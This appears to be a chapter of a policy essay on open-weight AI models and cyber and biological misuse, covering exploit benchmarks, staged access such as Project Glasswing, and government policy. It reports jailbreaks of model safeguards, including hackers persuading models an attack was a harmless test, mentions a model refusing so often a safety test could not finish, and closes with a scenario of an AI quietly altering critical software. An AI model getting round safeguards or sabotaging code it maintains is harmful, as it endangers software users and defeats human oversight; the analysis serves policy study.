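GLM-5.3 came out within about two months of GLM-5.2 and doesn't seem to have been much better protected. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's and AISI's results for other open models are consistent with theirs.

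Users can get around the safeguards on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of tricks that worked on almost any request to xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can still repair those models. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners controlled access. Z.ai couldn't correct the copies that people downloaded afterwards.

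AISI describes the result as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also counts permanence among the advantages of open models, because a provider can't alter or withdraw a model that people depend on. This advantage is particularly important for Buterin's argument. If a company like OpenBrain, or a government that took its advice, wanted to disarm everyone else, it could quickly cut off access to closed models but would have to find and destroy every copy of an open one.

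### How much the newest open models help an attacker

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the finished update reaches users, so a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. The model succeeded against six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to open a web page.

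*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the attacks relied on a flaw in Firefox that its developer, Mozilla, has since repaired after a warning from Epoch AI. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed even after the researchers spent about $100,000. The experiment also helped defenders, but only because the researchers told Mozilla what they had found.

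Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 can match a closed model at this kind of work. On ExploitBench, which is based on flaws in Chrome, it produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Kumari. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back, managed 56. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did. An open model can evidently go from no success to some success in one generation, and that kind of step matters for absolute capability.

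GLM-5.3 did much worse on longer operations. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes an evaluation by Irregular, a security company, in which a model had to carry out several dependent steps across a simulated network. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model. In separate tests, leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12. Irregular also examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 had apparently found flaws in public code. In about 80% of them, the model had used code it remembered from training, so it might do less well on software it had never seen.

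Cost is less of an obstacle to running such a model than to training it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best AI from no more than a year earlier. Z.ai has published a smaller version of GLM-5.3, called Flash. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn thinks almost anyone with some savings could keep Flash running day and night. A model that fails most of the time can still be useful to attackers if failed attempts cost little and go unnoticed.

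### Misuse in practice

Tests show what a model can do for an attacker, but not how many people will use it that way. Several publicly reported cases, including the break-in at Hugging Face, involved closed models. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages, but Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) says they mostly used closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions a study of terrorist groups that got around the safeguards of commercial chatbots.

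These cases show that keeping weights closed doesn't stop attackers from using AI. They don't show that open weights are harmless, because a company that runs a closed model can see suspicious requests and report them, whereas nobody may ever learn which model an attacker ran in private.

Biological weapons could do the most damage, and the experimental evidence about them is better than one might expect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks resembling the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

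AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

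The trial is evidence against the idea that the AI of 2025 could turn any amateur into a virologist. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because only nine people finished, which would make a moderate benefit hard to detect. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who may know better which questions to ask. Anyone can now download a model that is probably better than the ones the participants used, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

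### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove a model's training to refuse, a developer might do better to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), tested this. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

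They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier methods did. An attacker with enough relevant text and computing power could presumably still restore the knowledge, but that takes more work than switching off a model's refusals.

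In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford made the filter more precise by removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medicine as an ordinary model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although even their largest model was tiny compared with GLM-5.3.

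O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. A very capable model might also work out the information missing from its training data. Filtering has no effect on the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also suits biology better than hacking. Few people need a general-purpose model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a developer could give those few a special version. But almost everyone who protects software needs to know how attacks work. If Z.ai had removed that knowledge from GLM-5.2, the model would have been useless to Hugging Face in July. The company instead had GLM-5.3 practise finding security flaws.

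### SaferAI and Hugging Face

The Next Web reports a disagreement over what the Hugging Face case proves. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, had tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks nobody should publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do.

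Who is right depends largely on what has to be protected. Delangue's argument works well for Firefox, because Mozilla's repairs can reach every user automatically. It works less well for a hospital that takes years to install a repair. Opus 4.7's refusals support both men, because they show that closed safeguards can stop an attacker, but Hugging Face met the same kind of refusal when it was the victim.

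*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) reports experts' view that AI should eventually find and fix flaws before attackers can use them and write secure code from the start. For the next two or three years, however, they expect attackers to benefit before defenders do. One security researcher had watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after the announcement of a serious flaw and aim it at government customers.

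Buterin expects much the same order of events, with trouble in the short term and secure software later. So publishing strong hacking models does most of its harm early, while the benefit he has in mind, having many capable defenders when one AI threatens to dominate, may come years later. This is a reason to delay some releases rather than ban them, but in his scenario the leading AI may extend its lead during the delay.

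### What governments want

The United States supports open models but is uneasy that the best ones are Chinese. A June 2026 executive order lets the government examine certain AI models for up to 30 days before release. In August the White House showed companies its plan for these voluntary reviews, which left out open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would need testing at first, but open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

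The exemption seems backwards if the purpose is to catch mistakes before they become permanent, since a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. One defense is that open models trail by several months, so testing the leading closed models gives the government some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, though this helps only if somebody uses the warning to prepare.

Support for open models hasn't made them an official priority either. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House left them off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* reports that an official still described the administration's policy as "strong support" in November. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had written a letter against "premature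 restrictions" on open models, and Microsoft and Palantir also signed it. Amodei disagreed with parts of the letter because he thinks capable open models could help people make biological weapons. Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips if many people run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

American businesses already rely on Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report which found that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes work to different models, went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use. The report calls this dependence a deliberate Chinese strategy and recommends that America build up its own open models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose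 Chinese AI use*, the administration has discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it hasn't restricted the models themselves.

A second country that published strong models would serve Buterin's purposes even if China never withdrew its own. Defenders could compare models from two sources, and no single government could end the supply.

The European Union's AI Act excuses developers of general-purpose models from some of their paperwork if they publish the weights under a free licence. They must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models, open or closed, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

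The act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed is six for each active weight and each token. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

about a third of the threshold. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but the presumption alone would have missed the model on which DeepSeek built R1. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss models with greater absolute capability.

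The Next Web reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, says Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse of hacking or biology. Z.ai published no safety framework with GLM-5.2. China, whose companies make the strongest open models, therefore puts less pressure on them to prevent the misuse that worries CAISI and AISI, and foreign governments cannot recall a Chinese model once its weights are public.

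## Giving defenders new capabilities first

A developer can let selected defenders use a dangerous new model first, rather than keeping it secret or giving it to everyone at once. The defenders can then repair their software before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai all tried this approach, called staged access, in 2026 for their models' hacking abilities.

### Why the leader meets a danger first

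Staged access relies on a delay between the first developer to have a capability and everyone else. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain the delay in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. If a developer spends an amount i on training, its hardware turns the money into computing operations, f_h(i), and its algorithms turn the operations into performance:

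p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As hardware and algorithms improve, the same performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys better performance than before, so the biggest spender tends to reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones.

Suppose a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train at first, and the cost falls by three quarters each year, as Amodei guessed. A company with $100 million can train one after about 20 months, and a person with $10,000 after a little over eight years. By the time the smaller company can train the model, the leader's $1 billion buys one that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The leader can use that model to find flaws before the smaller company's model does.

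In practice the public waits months rather than years for new capabilities, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model skips the cost of training it. A developer that doesn't test its model thoroughly may also release a dangerous capability without noticing it, leaving defenders with no head start.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced AI from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Only a few companies can afford the most advanced AI, so a government can keep track of them. But a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone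 with enough soil. She thinks that trying to stop such a capability from ever spreading would be invasive and ineffective, and that people should use the delay to prepare.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They concluded that society should also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

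Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly see a capability coming and ends when it is widely available. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun. People can lengthen a buffer by forecasting better as well as by delaying releases. Many of the preparations Toner suggests don't need AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment and teaching infrastructure companies about the attacks they are likely to face.

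Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare. If a closed model gains a capability on 7 April, open models match it between 7 August and 7 November. Suppose a software company needs 30 days to find and confirm a flaw and 14 days to write a repair, and its customers take another 45 days to install it. The table shows who finishes in time.

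| Defender | Gets access | Finishes | If open models catch up on 7 August | If they catch up on 7 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early partner | 7 April | 5 July | 33 days to spare | 125 days to spare |
| Later partner | 2 June | 30 August | 23 days late | 69 days to spare |
| Early partner's customer that takes a year to install | Never | May 2027 | Over nine months late | Over six months late |

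In the first case, the later partner would still be nine days late even with an extra two weeks before the open model's release, as Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3. Earlier access would help that partner more, but it wouldn't help the slow customer much.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

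By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, went much more slowly. Anthropic had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had classified 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 and confirmed 1,094 as both real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

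If the remaining reports are equally reliable, the projects contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. At 75 repairs every six weeks, fixing them all would take about six years. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public had mostly not run out. Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws.

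On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, would get access across over 15 countries. A week later the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking requests. The early partners therefore had two months before the public got a comparable model, and the later ones had at most a week.

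### OpenAI and Z.ai

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported in July that GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test based on known flaws in Chrome, and that OpenAI reserved GPT-5.6's strongest defensive abilities for approved users. In September OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

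Z.ai also gave security partners a head start with GLM-5.3. Its two-week delay, announced on 14 August, is more unusual because the company intended to publish the weights anyway. In a post on X quoted by Axios, the company argued that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

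Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from the later stages of training. This makes it harder to forecast a capability well before it arrives. It also makes a two-week head start for defenders look rather short, since serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks on average to repair.

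### Whether open models have matched Mythos Preview

The first serious candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts in April and averaged 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, completed it in six of ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

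GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. Z.ai reported a score of 54% on ExploitBench, compared with the 57% CAISI reported for Mythos Preview, although they used different set-ups. Anthropic's own comparison of the two models had similar results. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the leading models of August. On another test, ExploitGym, it succeeded at 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 293.

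An open model roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into attacks within about four and a half months, near the short end of AISI's range. The evidence that open models have caught up is weaker for long attacks on whole networks, because GLM-5.3 fell far short of the leading closed models in Irregular's tests. As recently as July, a founder of Semgrep told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks.

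Some of the ability may never have been exclusive. In April the security company AISLE gave eight models a piece of code containing one of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight found the flaw, including a small open model. But AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code, and finding it among millions of lines is a large part of the work. The models were less consistent on a second flaw, and one classified the faulty code as safe.

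### The PHP flaws of October

In October, defenders had a head start on a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and nearly lost that lead at the last moment. Researchers had suspected the flaw since 2004, but nobody could build a working attack until two groups did so with AI. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, a company called Calif used OpenAI's models as part of an OpenAI defence programme, and Google's Wiz used Google's own.

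PHP's maintainers told website owners to expect a fix in 18 hours. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* describes how an accidentally released video revealed enough for others to work out the attack more than 12 hours before the fix was due. A security company then published its own fix six hours early. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Hackening* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had found the flaw independently the same night it heard something was coming.

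Several governments took websites offline. The first official patch didn't cover older versions of PHP, and volunteers did much of the work on those. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions.

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox used the patch gap, which *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) defines as the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. A defender who has fixed a flaw therefore still has to get the fix installed before attackers work out what it repairs.

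Defenders were fixing more flaws by then. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that Microsoft's October update, its largest ever, fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently found with Claude. But the number of publicly disclosed flaws had also doubled that year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the slow, manual process used for PHP wouldn't work for the number of flaws to come. He suggested that governments might have to repair vulnerable servers themselves, Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports.

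Attackers don't always have to wait for open weights either. Mother Jones also describes attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America by hackers who used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's company formerly called xAI. The hackers got past some of the safeguards by persuading the models that the activity was part of a harmless test. If a closed model's safeguards fail, the buffer ends when the company releases the model to the public.

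### The case for wider access

Anthropic says it is restricting Mythos Preview because no company has safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Without them, a public release would make it easy for almost anyone to attack flawed software. Anthropic also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but only after a dangerous period.

Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine". By then GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little sign of the disaster people had predicted from an open Mythos. After October's events, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how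 people maintain software.

The quiet September he cites may show that the danger was exaggerated, or that the head start worked, since defenders had been using Mythos Preview and similar models for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. An open release in April would have given attackers the model before defenders had made those repairs.

Other critics worry more about what restrictions could lead to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner shares much of this concern but favours short delays. A delay of a few months requires only the leading companies to hold something back, whereas a permanent ban would require controlling everyone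 who might catch up.

### What staged access does to the case for many defenders

Buterin wants other AIs to be close behind the leader, but a defender with early access wants attackers to be far behind. Both are possible if several closed companies are level with one another and open models trail them by months. Defenders would still keep their head start only if every leading company restricted its model. If five companies reach a capability together and each independently has an 80% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five do is 33%. More rivals make the head start harder to guarantee, so staged access works most reliably under the kind of concentrated lead that Buterin fears.

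Faster progress makes the buffer less useful even if it stays the same length. At ten times the usual pace, the leader makes 40 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in four months, while hospitals install updates no faster than before. Toner herself doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval.

The developer also decides whom to protect. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of the second group could affect more than 100 million people. This choice is sensible because a repair to shared software also protects people who never had access to the model, but it does less for a small country that runs its own unusual systems. Anthropic says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools,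 but by June it had given access to about 200 organisations.

Governments can overrule the developer's choice. SC Media mentions an American export directive, lifted by July, that restricted access to Anthropic's latest models. A foreign defender that relied on those models could have lost access without doing anything wrong. Lawfare warns that an approval process with unclear standards may reward companies for good relations with the government as much as for safety.

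Early access to hacking tools is meant to help defenders against human attackers, and Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. Many of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes for software flaws as well as find them. If a model like Agent-4 wrote the fixes, staged access would let it alter the world's most important software before anyone outside the AI company had a model good enough to check the changes.
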